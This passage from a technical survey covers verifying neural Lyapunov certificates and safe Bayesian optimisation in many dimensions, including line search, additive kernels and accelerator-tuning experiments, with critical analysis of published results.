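A certificate can also be too small because V has the wrong shape. A quadratic V certifies only ellipses, and the true region of attraction is usually not an ellipse. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) learn the shape by setting V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network. They design each layer to output zero exactly when its input is zero, so V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the network's weights. Only the decrease condition remains to be checked.

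Training works by classification. The computer samples states just outside the current certified region and simulates them forward for a number of steps. If a state ends up inside the region, it will also reach the target, so the computer labels it safe. It then adjusts the weights so that the region grows towards the safe states, and certifies the region again. In the pendulum test, a network with three layers of 64 units certified most of the true region of attraction, and more of it than a quadratic or polynomial V did.

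The method still uses the grid check with the same margin, so the computation required grows just as fast. The network can increase it further, because the usual bound on its Lipschitz constant, the product of its layers' constants, is often far too high. Richards and colleagues also report that the decrease condition tended to fail near the target during training, and they gave states there extra weight. Their certified region can shrink between updates, and they do not prove that it approaches the true one.

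### Algebra and satisfiability solvers

Some methods, such as sum-of-squares programming, use algebra to prove the decrease condition for a whole region without testing separate points. The pendulum's V, for example, is 2θ² + (θ + ω)², a sum of squares that is positive everywhere except at the target. If the dynamics are polynomial, the decrease condition is also a polynomial inequality, and an optimiser can search for a way to write it as a sum of squares.

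The unknowns form a matrix with one row per monomial (a product of powers of the state variables). If V has degree 6 and the system has cubic dynamics in continuous time, the rate of change of V has degree 8, and the matrix needs all monomials up to degree 4. There are 15 of them for two state variables, 70 for four and 1,820 for twelve. The number of monomials grows far more slowly than the number of grid points, but the matrix for twelve variables has about 1.7 million independent entries, which is very large for this type of optimiser.

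The sum-of-squares method also requires polynomial dynamics, and a motor's torque limit makes the dynamics non-polynomial. Richards and colleagues computed a sum-of-squares function for a pendulum without the limit, and it certified only a small region for the pendulum with the limit. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) found that numerical errors can also make these functions invalid. They ran an exact check on the sum-of-squares functions for their benchmark systems, and only the pendulum's passed.

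Chang and colleagues trained the controller and V together and checked them with dReal, a satisfiability solver. Such a solver decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Here the formula describes a state where V is not positive or does not fall. If dReal finds such a state, they add it to the training data and continue training. If dReal reports that none exists, that is a proof. A state it finds may in fact narrowly satisfy both conditions, because dReal works to a finite precision, but this only adds an unnecessary training example.

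The formula leaves out a small ball around the target, where V and its change are too close to zero for the solver to handle. In the pendulum's final check, this ball had a radius of 0.2 and the certified domain a radius of 6. The solver times, presumably in seconds though the table gives no unit, were 0.6 for the pendulum, 51 for a hovering fan with six state variables and 458 for a two-link robot with four. The robot took nine times as long as the fan despite having fewer variables, so the complexity of the formula can matter more than the number of variables. For these two larger systems, the researchers relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble, so neither has a full proof of the original conditions.

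### Branch-and-bound verifiers

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses α,β-CROWN, a program that verifies neural networks. For a given box of states, the program bounds every nonlinear operation in the calculation above and below by linear functions, then combines these into one bound on how badly any state in the box could violate the decrease condition. If the bound shows no violation, the whole box passes. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in two and checks each half.

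This is adaptive refinement with a better margin, because the program computes each box's margin from the complete calculation and can use some of the cancellation that the formula for L_Δv ignores. It also runs on graphics processors, which handle many boxes at once. The bounds have to be tighter close to the target, so Yang and colleagues changed the program to split the boxes there first.

Yang and colleagues also stopped checking states that the certificate does not need. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box and then certified the largest region V < ρ that fits inside it. The new condition applies only to states in the box with V < ρ. From each of these, V must fall by a fixed fraction and the next state must stay in the box. For a planar quadrotor, which moves only in a vertical plane, the earlier condition always had counterexamples during training, while the new one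 led to a proof.

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the networks to be easy to verify. They trained on the verifier's bounds for whole boxes of states, whereas Yang and colleagues had trained on individual states that violate the condition. They also split the difficult boxes during training, and the final check starts from the resulting boxes.

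| System | State dimension | Check by Yang and colleagues | Check by Shi and colleagues | Boxes examined in the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12 |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 134,187 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 17,940 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 154 million |
| Planar quadrotor with a lidar sensor | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion |

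In the second and last rows, the controller receives only sensor readings and has to estimate the state. The check must also cover the estimation errors, which doubles the number of dimensions. The short times also depend on training, which took Shi and colleagues 1.5 hours for the six-dimensional quadrotor and 2 hours for the eight-dimensional one. Without the boxes from training, the eight-dimensional check did not finish in 12 hours.

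The certified region in the last row is 164 times larger in volume than the one Yang and colleagues verified, but it fills only 0.11% of the box under study. This share looks small partly because the box has eight dimensions. A smaller box that spans 43% of the full one along each axis would fill about the same share.

Spread evenly, 2.7 billion boxes in eight dimensions are about 15 per axis. If a full quadrotor with twelve state variables also needed 15 per axis, checking its 1.3 × 10¹⁴ boxes at the same speed would take about four years. This is a rough extrapolation, and a harder system could need more boxes per axis, but four years is far less than the billions of years for the uniform grid.

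A computer proof also relies on correct software. Yang and colleagues found that a 2023 verifier by Wu and co-authors had skipped parts of the box for a six-dimensional aircraft model. After they corrected the error, the method no longer worked on that system.

### The largest verified systems

The methods improved in 2025 and 2026, but a single check of a neural controller can still handle only about eight dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on higher derivatives.

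A bound based only on how fast a function can change has an error proportional to the width of the box. If the program also uses the slope at the centre and a limit on the curvature, the error shrinks with the square of the width, and with third derivatives it shrinks with the cube. If the simplest bound needed 100 boxes per axis and the constants were comparable, a third-order bound would need about 5. With twelve variables, that is about 10⁸ boxes instead of 10²⁴. The actual saving is smaller, because each box takes longer to evaluate and the derivative limits usually grow with the size of the system.

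Higher-dimensional examples often come without a proof. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) includes a candidate Lyapunov function for a ten-dimensional system. The function passed numerical tests, including one on 262,144 random states close to the target, but the paper calls this numerical evidence, not a verified certificate, and says such proofs remain challenging for both dReal and α,β-CROWN. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) likewise call scalability the central obstacle to verifying nonlinear systems with neural controllers.

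One earlier ten-dimensional example does have a proof. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023), the researchers kept the network small so that a solver could verify it. They note that the function covers only a local part of the system's region of attraction, so the example offers limited insight into what neural Lyapunov functions can do.

### Checking subsystems separately

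Larger systems become tractable if they consist of weakly connected parts. Each part i gets a function V_i with a limit c_i. The computer checks that V_i cannot rise above c_i as long as every other part stays within its own limit. If all parts pass, none can be the first to leave, so the whole system stays inside the combined region. Convergence to the target requires a further condition on how strongly the parts affect each other.

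When a system is split into subsystems, the computation needed to check a certificate depends mainly on the dimension of the largest one. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) derives a similar result for network size, which grows exponentially only with that dimension. A grid with 100 values per axis has 10²⁰ points for ten state variables. Checking the variables in five separate pairs takes only 50,000 points, provided each check assumes the worst-case influence of the other pairs.

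Liu, Meng and colleagues used this approach in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (2024) to verify systems that satisfiability solvers could not handle whole. The software package *LyZNet* (2024) verifies a ten-dimensional system as five two-dimensional ones, and the 2023 work on physics-informed networks verified a 20-dimensional network of oscillators in the same way.

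These systems are large, but each part is small and the parts connect in a known pattern, which the user of LyZNet has to specify by hand. A single robot is harder to divide into parts. A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, so its position controller constantly disturbs its orientation. Allowing for the worst case of such strong connections may leave no region that can be certified.

### Verifying every model in a confidence band

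Most of these proofs assume a known model, an assumption Shi and colleagues state explicitly. In safe exploration, the decrease condition must hold for every model inside the GP's confidence band, which adds several difficulties.

The band around the predicted next state must be narrow compared with the state's motion. For the pendulum at the edge of its region, V falls by 0.0040 and L_V is 0.87, so even with an infinitely fine grid the prediction error can be at most 0.0046, about a third of the distance the state moves in one step. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target. Noisy measurements never reduce the error to zero, so some neighbourhood of the target stays uncertified unless the engineer builds the known resting point into the model.

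The verifier must also account for the GP's model error. It could treat the error in each state variable as an extra input that ranges over the band, but a system with six state variables would then need a check in twelve dimensions. The bound L_V·β·σ avoids the extra inputs but widens the margin. Either way, the verifier must evaluate σ in every box. With 10,000 measurements, evaluating σ once in each of 2.7 billion boxes takes about a month on the processor assumed above. The learner must repeat the check to benefit from new data, although Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that it can safely keep using an already certified controller in the meantime.

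Only small systems have passed this kind of test. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a pendulum with two state variables, and Yang and colleagues report that a 2022 method by Zhou and co-authors for unknown systems also handled only two. *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024) derives a certified region from a GP's error bound, but it assumes a suitable V is known in advance. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) combines GP error bounds with barrier functions, which are related to Lyapunov functions and bound the probability that a noisy system leaves a safe set.

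A proof about a learned model does not cover the true system without a bound on the difference between the two. For example, a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the true dynamics of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate them. Without such a bound, a successful proof there covers only the network.

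Some researchers build the error bound into the controller to avoid searching over states afterwards. *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) designs a controller that cancels the learned dynamics and tolerates the remaining error. Its bound uses the largest standard deviation anywhere in the domain, so one poorly explored region makes the controller more conservative everywhere. The planner of Prajapat and colleagues checks only the states along its current plan, but must repeat the check for every new plan.

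*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the band with finitely many models drawn from the GP. If there are enough models, then with high probability at least one is close to the true dynamics everywhere, and a controller that satisfies the constraints on every model also satisfies them on the real system. The paper describes its bound on the required number of models as a conservative worst case.

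## Searching one line at a time

In parameter tuning, a learner can avoid a grid over all d inputs by searching along one straight line at a time. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) introduced this method as LineBO in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*. The learner keeps a single GP over all inputs. It picks a line through the best point found so far and runs ordinary Bayesian optimisation on it until it knows the line's best value to within ε. Then it moves to the line's estimated best point, picks a new direction and repeats.

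Searching a line requires very few candidates. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, used 300 evenly spaced points per line, compared with 10¹³ in the ten-input grid described earlier. After 600 measurements, computing the standard deviation at 300 points takes about 10⁸ operations, or about a millisecond on the processor assumed earlier.

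The three usual ways to choose the direction are to draw it at random, to change one parameter at a time, and to estimate which way the score improves fastest. For the estimate, the learner takes about 2d measurements near the current best point and follows the slope of the GP's mean. With 40 parameters, that is about 80 measurements before each line search.

### Why the certificate holds on a line

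SafeLineBO uses SafeOpt to search each line. The search is easy because a safe set that grows from one point on a line is an interval, and only its two ends can extend it. Kirschner and colleagues base the safety of each line search on SafeOpt's guarantee.

A single GP over all inputs gives joint safety directly, because a valid confidence bound holds at every input and therefore on every line the learner might choose.

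The learner can also fit a new GP to each line, which keeps the matrices small. This requires a norm bound for the function on the line alone. Let the line consist of the points x₀ + s·l, where l has length 1, and let f_L(s) = f(x₀ + s·l) be the function along it. The kernel on the line is

k_L(s, s′) = k(x₀ + s·l, x₀ + s′·l).

By a standard result about RKHSs, the norm of f_L under k_L is the smallest norm of any function on the full domain that agrees with f_L on the line. Since f is one of these functions,

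‖f_L‖ ≤ ‖f‖ ≤ B.

The engineer can therefore use the same B on every line. For a squared exponential kernel with a single length-scale, k_L is the one-dimensional squared exponential kernel with that length-scale. For example, a hill of height 1 in the shape of the original kernel has norm 1. Along a line that passes one length-scale from the hill's centre, its height and norm are both 0.61.

If each line gets a new GP, each line's bounds can fail, so each line needs a smaller δ. In the one-gain example with B = 3, the valid multiplier after one trial was 6.26. If the learner plans 1,000 lines and gives each a thousandth of δ, the multiplier rises to 7.9, and the first trial certifies 0.16 length-scales to each side instead of 0.21. The grid on a line is fine enough to have candidates within that distance, unlike the earlier grid, which had steps of 0.2.

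A single GP avoids this split, but its multiplier β grows with all the data. After 100 measurements too far apart to inform one another, β would be about 25 with the noise level of the one-gain example. A new GP with ten measurements on its line needs a β of at most about 11, even with δ divided among 1,000 lines. However, the new GP does not use the learner's measurements elsewhere, so the learner may have to certify the same region again.

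### How many lines the search needs

Kirschner and colleagues prove two convergence rates for random directions, both without a safety limit. The first depends on the effective dimension d_e, the number of directions along which the function varies. If a laser's output depends only on three combinations of 40 settings, d_e is 3. The learner does not need to know d_e. After K lines, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall from the global optimum is at most of order

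(log(1/δ)/K)^(2/(d_e − 1)) + ε.

δ is the chance that the search falls short, separate from the chance of an unsafe trial. The exponent comes from the chance p that a random line passes close to the optimum. Near its maximum, a smooth function drops by at most a constant times the squared distance, so every point in a ball around the optimum with radius proportional to √τ has a shortfall of at most τ. A line extends in one direction and can miss the ball in the other d_e − 1, so p is proportional to the radius to the power d_e − 1, or τ^((d_e − 1)/2). The chance that all K lines miss is at most e^(−Kp). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for K gives the rate.

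For a shortfall of 0.1 and log(1/δ) = 3 (δ ≈ 0.05), the formula gives K = 3 × 10^((d_e − 1)/2) if all constants are 1. The table assumes ten measurements per line and 600 measurements every 15 minutes, the pace of the laser experiment below.

| Effective dimension d_e | Lines | Measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 300 | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 300 | 3,000 | 75 minutes |
| 7 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 hours |
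| 11 | 300,000 | 3 million | 52 days |

The method therefore handles many inputs only if the function varies along few directions. Kirschner and colleagues note that no method can avoid exponential growth with d_e, the number of these directions, in the worst case.

The second rate applies once the search is near a local optimum, where the function curves like a bowl in every direction. Let c be the ratio of the smallest to the largest curvature. On average, the squared slope along a random direction is 1/d of the squared steepest slope, so searching each line multiplies the expected shortfall by at most 1 − c/d. With d = 40 inputs, about 91 lines are enough to reduce the shortfall tenfold if c = 1, and about 920 if c = 0.1.

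The errors left on each line add up to at most ε·d/c, so the learner must search each line more precisely as d grows. With a squared exponential kernel and T measurements in total, the expected shortfall is of order

d^(3/2) · √(log T / T).

Ignoring the logarithm, halving this shortfall takes four times as much data for any d. The table in the section on confidence bounds gave a factor of 64 for a general function with ten inputs and a Matérn kernel. The difference comes from assuming that the search is already inside a bowl. The number of measurements still grows with d³, so doubling the number of inputs takes eight times as many measurements. The search may also end at a local optimum.

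### Safe points that the line search misses

If an unsafe stretch lies between the learner and a better region on the same line, SafeOpt stops at the edge of that stretch, so the global rate does not carry over to SafeLineBO. Kirschner and colleagues point out that this cannot happen if the safe set is convex, because the straight path from any safe point to the optimum stays inside it. They mention a U-shaped safe set as a case that SafeOpt can solve but line search cannot.

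Suppose two gains a and b each run from 0 to 3, and every setting is safe except those with 1 < a < 2 and b > 1. The safe settings form a U, with the unsafe ones between its arms. The score is b + a/2, and the learner starts near the top of the left arm. The best setting is (3, 3), at the top of the right arm, with a score of 4.5.

SafeOpt can expand down the left arm, along the base and up the right arm if its confidence intervals become narrow enough to certify these steps. SafeLineBO can climb at most to the top right corner of the left arm, where the score is close to 3.5. Every straight line from that corner to the right arm crosses the slot. SafeLineBO may measure settings further down, but no score in the base exceeds 2.5, so its best point stays where it is and every later line passes through that point.

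*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how, even with a convex safe set, LineBO can get stuck at a suboptimal point on the boundary when the optimum is also on the boundary. Few directions from such a point are both safe and uphill, and their share shrinks as the learner approaches the optimum.

With a single flat limit, a random line offers a safe improvement with probability φ/180°, where φ is the angle between the direction in which the score rises fastest and the direction that leads most directly across the limit. This probability is 1 in 18 at 10 degrees and 1 in 180 at 1 degree, regardless of d. Several limits together make it much smaller. If ten limits at right angles to each other meet at a point, only 1 in 512 random lines through that point leads back into the safe region. Changing one parameter at a time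 avoids this problem if each limit concerns a separate parameter.

The log-barrier paper compares LineBO with a method that takes gradient steps short enough to stay safe. The test function was a single hill with 2, 10 and 20 inputs, and a limit placed the best safe point on the boundary of the safe set. LineBO took 13 seconds with 2 inputs and 1,038 seconds with 20, while the gradient method took 0.8 and 2.7 seconds with the same number of queries as LineBO in each case. The gradient method finds only local optima. When the researchers moved the limit so that the optimum lay inside the safe set, LineBO could be very efficient.

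Kirschner and colleagues had tested SafeLineBO in the easier situation, where the score was also the safety function, as in the test by Fiedler and colleagues. A trial was safe if its score stayed above a threshold, so the safety margin grew with every step uphill. The test functions had two, six and ten inputs, and included the ten-input hill that Fiedler and colleagues also used. Kirschner and colleagues' line methods had clearly lower regret than SafeOpt and its particle-swarm version.

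### Tuning the Swiss free-electron laser

A free-electron laser accelerates electrons to produce short X-ray pulses. Operators adjust many settings to make the pulses as strong as possible, and bad settings cause electron losses that can damage the machine. Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to adjust 5 to 40 settings, selected by experts, on SwissFEL, a laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland.

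They compared LineBO with Nelder–Mead, a standard search method that moves a small set of trial points towards better scores. Both methods started from the same detuned settings, and limited machine time allowed only two runs of each. LineBO, with estimated uphill directions, converged faster and reached higher pulse energies. In the test with a safety limit, it outperformed the previous expert settings after about 600 steps, or 15 minutes. A robot that needed a minute for each trial would take ten hours to run 600 steps.

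The safety limit in these experiments was a minimum pulse energy, because the loss monitoring system was unavailable for technical reasons. This limit is useful while other scientists are using the beam, but it doesn't protect the machine from electron losses. It also applies to the quantity that the learner is maximising, so the optimum again has the widest margin. SafeLineBO kept to the limit, while ordinary LineBO tried settings that violated it. The safe version also converged faster, because the limit kept it away from poor settings.

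The 2019 LineBO paper claims tuning "with up to 40 parameters on a continuous domain while satisfying safe operation constraints", but the 40-parameter run was probably not constrained, and the largest run with a documented safety limit had 24 parameters. *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL* (Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues) describes the same experiments in more detail. Its comparison with and without the limit used 24 settings, all target values for the beam position. The single 40-parameter run added five magnet strengths and eleven gap widths, and it reached good values after 800 steps. The plot of that run shows no safety limit, and the text does not mention one. Hiller (2019), in *Machine Learning at PSI*, also labels the safety-constrained test as having 24 parameters and shows the 40-parameter run separately. The caption in the LineBO paper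 credits the 40-parameter run to LineBO, not SafeLineBO.

### A safety stop at a proton accelerator

The 2022 paper tests the method on the institute's High-Intensity Proton Accelerator, where a protection system shuts off the beam if any of 224 signals, mostly currents, temperatures and beam losses, crosses its limit. The learner adjusts focusing magnet strengths to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. During a line search, this version of LineBO also never moves a setting more than 10% of its range from the current best point, because the machine's feedback systems need time to settle after a large change.

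In a test with five magnets at low beam intensity, Nelder–Mead triggered the protection system after 12 steps and unconstrained LineBO after 19. The safe versions reduced the losses without triggering it. At full intensity, with 16 magnets, the version that searched along estimated directions completed two runs. The version that changed one magnet at a time was meant to be safe, but it triggered a shutdown after about 110 steps.

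Kirschner and colleagues suspect either wrong confidence bounds or noise in a signal that was very close to its limit. To save time, they had combined the 224 constraints into one by taking the largest normalised signal. The maximum of several smooth functions usually has a kink where one function overtakes another. A function with a kink has infinite norm under the Matérn kernel they used (ν = 2.5), so no value of B makes the bound valid. This run also had no safety margin. The GP bounds the average signal at a setting, but the protection system reacts to individual readings, so a setting can be safe on average and still trigger a shutdown.

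They recommend more cautious settings after such a failure, including a margin of 10% below each limit and shorter length-scales. They used these settings at low intensity with five magnets, so the result with 16 magnets and 224 signals comes from the less cautious version with one combined constraint. Modelling each signal separately avoids the kinks, but a 95% joint guarantee then requires a δ of about 0.0002 for each of the 224 bounds. Separate models also take computation, and the safe versions needed about 1.5 seconds per step, mostly because of the number of constraints.

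Line search helps with the length-scale problem because the software can plot the GP's prediction and the predicted safe interval along the current line. An operator who knows the machine can spot an interval that is too wide and shorten the length-scale before the next trial. In one of the paper's simulated examples, a length-scale of 0.5 instead of 0.1 or 0.2 makes the first safe interval too wide and leads to an unsafe query. An operator might catch such an error on the plot, but the certificate then depends on the operator's judgement.

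The paper reports another SwissFEL test, this time with 16 loss monitors combined into a single constraint. The researchers observed no losses. The text says they tuned 10 settings, but the plot's caption says 24.

### LineBO against newer methods

LineBO has since fallen behind other methods for ordinary optimisation with many inputs. In *BOIDS*, Ngo, Ha and colleagues (2024) say it has a strong theoretical foundation but, citing earlier comparisons, call it "not empirically competitive" with recent methods. They suggest this is because random directions ignore what the data show about where good points lie, and because a single line contains few of the points that might be worth trying.

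Their own method, BOIDS, draws its lines towards the best points found so far and uses the GP to select the most promising line. Its search for the next query starts on that line but can move into the rest of the domain. They report that it outperformed other leading methods on a range of benchmarks, none of which required every trial to be safe.

A safe learner could use the better directions without changing its proof. But if it moved off the line, it would again have to search a high-dimensional safe set, and could no longer find the ends of the safe interval by checking a few hundred points.

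## Additive kernels and random low-dimensional embeddings

Line search makes it easy to choose the next trial, but a GP over all inputs still has wide confidence bounds. Narrowing them requires a stronger assumption about the function. One option is to assume that it is a sum of terms that each depend on a few inputs. Another is to assume that it varies along only a few directions, so the learner can search a random low-dimensional slice of the domain.

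### Sums of small terms

Consider a robot arm with ten joints and two gains per joint. If the joints hardly disturb one another, the arm's total tracking error is roughly a sum of ten terms, each depending on one pair of gains. Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015), in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, study functions of this form,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_G(x_G),

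where x₁, …, x_G are separate groups of inputs. If each term has its own kernel, the kernel of f is the sum k₁ + … + k_G.

This changes how much T measurements can reveal. For any two kernel matrices K₁ and K₂,

ln det(I + (K₁ + K₂)/λ) ≤ ln det(I + K₁/λ) + ln det(I + K₂/λ),

so the information gain of the sum is at most the sum of the groups' information gains. For squared exponential kernels on groups of at most g inputs, Kandasamy and his co-authors bound γ_T by a constant times d·g^g·(log T)^(g+1). The number of inputs d now appears as a factor, not in the exponent. They later reported an error in their analysis, which they link to their regret bound. The inequality above gives the linear growth in d independently.

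For the arm, the table compares an additive kernel over ten pairs of gains with a single kernel over all 20 gains. Both use Matérn kernels with ν = 2.5 and λ = 1, on a domain five length-scales wide along each input, and each pair has a tenth of the prior variance. The pair figures sum the information in each wave of a two-input kernel, which gives about 17 per pair after 1,000 measurements. The single-kernel figures assume measurements at different corners of the domain, which are practically independent.

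| Measurements T | γ_T, ten pairs | γ_T, one 20-input kernel | γ_T/√T, ten pairs | γ_T/√T, one kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most 170 | 347 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | at most 2,900 | 347,000 | 2.9 | 347 |

After 1,000 measurements, the pairs only halve γ_T. Their main advantage is that their rough half-width γ_T/√T shrinks with more data, while the single kernel's grows. But it shrinks slowly, and after a million measurements it is still far above the prior standard deviation of 1.

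An additive kernel also lets a single trial certify settings farther away. In the one-gain example with the valid multiplier of 6.26, a trial certified settings up to 0.21 length-scales away. With ten pairs and squared exponential kernels, a learner that changes only one pair can move up to 0.71 length-scales, because the other nine pairs still match the tested setting.

The same norm bound B = 3 is now a stronger assumption, though. If group j has the share w_j of the prior variance, the squared norm of f is the smallest possible value of

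‖f₁‖²/w₁ + … + ‖f_G‖²/w_G

over all ways of splitting f into group terms. With w_j = 0.1, B = 3 allows ten terms of norm 0.3 each, or a single term of norm 0.95. If all the variation comes from one joint and its term has norm 3, B has to be 9.5, and the reach falls to 0.19 length-scales. The additive kernel therefore extends the reach only when the variation is spread over many groups.

### An interaction that the groups leave out

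If the function is not a sum of the chosen terms, the bounds can be badly wrong. Suppose two gains a and b each run from 0 to 3 length-scales, and the safety margin is f(a, b) = 1.5 − ab/3. Raising either gain alone from 0 leaves the margin at 1.5, but raising both makes the machine oscillate, and at (3, 3) the margin is −1.5.

An engineer has tested (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and all three trials scored 1.5. The learner uses the additive kernel ½k(a, a′) + ½k(b, b′), with the squared exponential kernel and noise of the one-gain example. For any sum of a term in a and a term in b,

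f(3, 3) = f(3, 0) + f(0, 3) − f(0, 0),

which here gives 1.5. The GP predicts 1.47 at (3, 3) with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the truth lies 17 standard deviations below the prediction. With B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the valid formula gives a multiplier of 7.4 and a lower bound of 0.21. The learner certifies (3, 3) and runs an unsafe trial.

Increasing B does not solve the problem, because f is not a sum of single-gain terms and so has infinite norm under this kernel. Adding the product k(a, a′)·k(b, b′) to the kernel helps. If all three terms have equal weight, the standard deviation at (3, 3) rises to 0.84, and the learner rejects the setting even with β = 2.

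A learner could look for the interaction with small, safe steps, but that takes many trials. At a = b = 0.6, the interaction lowers the margin by 0.12. Detecting it requires combining the scores at four settings, which gives an estimate with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. Reducing that to 0.04, a third of the effect, takes 25 repetitions of all four trials, or 100 trials for a single pair of gains.

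### Tuning a motor with an additive kernel

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, designed SafeCtrlBO for machines with several coupled controllers and roughly 6 to 20 gains. The algorithm gives each gain j its own squared exponential kernel z_j. To form the kernel of order q, it multiplies the z_j within each group of q gains and sums the products over all such groups. Order 1 covers the effects of single gains, order 2 adds interactions between pairs, and so on. The engineer chooses which orders to include and how much weight each gets.

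SafeCtrlBO first expands the safe set and then optimises within it. In the first stage, it avoids SafeOpt's slow search for expanders by measuring the most uncertain setting near the edge of the safe set, where the lower confidence bound is close to the threshold. In the second stage, it picks the certified setting with the highest upper confidence bound.

The safety guarantee depends on the usual confidence bound, with γ_T and the norm bound B defined for the additive kernel. Wang and colleagues state that the additive form is a modelling assumption and that an arbitrary function need not have a small norm under this kernel. Their edge rule finds the same query as a search of the whole outer region only if uncertainty grows steadily towards the edge. If it doesn't, the learner may explore less efficiently, but every query still comes from the certified set.

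Their theorem on expansion makes no use of the additive structure. For a first-order kernel, it calls for a number of trials equal to the product, over all d inputs, of

√d · (σ_f/ε_σ) · (L_j/ℓ_j),

with each factor rounded up. L_j/ℓ_j is the width of the safe region in length-scales, σ_f is the prior standard deviation of one input's term and ε_σ is the uncertainty that the learner may leave. With six gains, a region five length-scales wide and σ_f/ε_σ = 2, that makes 25⁶, or about 244 million trials. A proof that used the additive structure would probably require far fewer, because the learner could study the effect of each gain separately.

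On test functions with two, six and ten inputs, SafeCtrlBO and the other safe methods never crossed the safety threshold in 100 runs each. An unconstrained method crossed it in 12,557 of its 20,000 trials on the ten-input function. As in several earlier tests, the score was also the safety function. The ten-input function was again the hill exp(−4|x|²). It is a product of ten one-input factors, so it is a pure tenth-order interaction, which no sum of low-order terms can match exactly.

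The hardware test tuned six gains of an electric motor's speed and current controllers. Each method had five runs of 100 trials. SafeCtrlBO found the best controller, which reduced the overshoot from 11.8 to 0.96 radians per second and settled slightly faster than the original. The published scores do not match the paper's scoring formula, which gives 26 rather than 11.7 for the original controller's response, but the new controller ranks first with either set of scores.

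SafeCtrlBO broke a threshold in 39 of its 500 trials. Most of these violations concerned performance or steady-state error, which Wang and colleagues treat as soft limits. They report no violation of the hard limit on control energy, which protects the hardware. However, the learner had certified the soft limits with the same kind of confidence bound as the hard limit, and if those bounds had been jointly valid, a run with even one violation would have been rare. The additive kernel is not clearly the cause, since a version of SafeOpt without it also had 39 violations. Wang and colleagues set the hyperparameters of both methods by hand in their simulations, and they warn that the guarantee depends on well-calibrated intervals.

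In this test, the kernel included all six orders, or 63 terms. It left out no interactions but lost most of the theoretical advantage, as the paper acknowledges. Iterations were also slow, taking about 48 seconds each with SafeOpt's expander search and 28 seconds with the edge rule. With 20 gains, a kernel with all orders would have more than a million terms.

### Learning the groups from data

Engineers often don't know which inputs interact. There are 654,729,075 ways to split 20 inputs into ten pairs, so a learner can't compare them all. Every 25 trials, Kandasamy and colleagues draw about d random groupings of the d inputs and keep the one under which the data are most probable. With 20 inputs, a random pairing puts two given inputs together with probability 1/19, so 20 draws have a 66% chance of including a particular pair at least once. The chance that at least one of the 20 draws contains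 two particular pairs at once is only 6%.

For optimisation, an imperfect grouping is often good enough. In one set of experiments, additive models with small groups beat an ordinary GP on several functions that were not additive. The simpler model needs less data, and the algorithm can search each group separately. With 20 inputs split into ten pairs and 20 values per input, it searches 4,000 candidates instead of the full grid of about 10²⁶. But a safe learner can't choose the values for each pair independently, because the safety limit applies to the sum of all the terms.

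In *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) selected interaction orders instead of groups. They tuned nine gains of a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. From 36 initial trials, they computed a regularised fitting error for each of the nine orders and kept the best three (orders 2, 3 and 4). The tuned controller scored about 81 after roughly 80 trials, whereas LineBO reached 68.6 after 200.

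The 36 trials covered the whole nine-dimensional domain, and the paper describes no safety check for them. On a real quadrotor, these trials could cause the crashes the method is supposed to prevent. The choice of order was also close, since the fitting errors of orders 2 and 3 differed by 0.6% and those of the best and worst orders by only 12%.

Neither paper proves that the confidence bounds remain valid when the kernel is chosen from the data. Data collected inside a small safe set also provide little evidence of interactions that matter farther out, as the example with two gains shows.

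One way to keep the certificate is to fix in advance a kernel that contains every grouping the engineer considers possible. For 20 inputs, a kernel with all 190 pairs covers every split into pairs. If the pairs have equal weights, the norm of a function with ten pair terms is √19, or about 4.4, times its norm under the correct ten-pair kernel, so the norm bound B rises from 3 to 13. The learner doesn't have to guess the grouping, but its bounds are wider. The certificate still doesn't cover interactions among three or more inputs.

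### Random subspaces

The other assumption is a low effective dimension d_e. Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*, exploit it without finding the d_e directions that matter. Their algorithm, REMBO, draws a d × m matrix A with independent standard Gaussian entries and searches over vectors z with only m entries, using

x = Az.

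If m ≥ d_e, then with probability 1 every value of f occurs at some point Az, because f depends only on the component of x in the d_e effective directions, and Az can match any such component with a suitable z.

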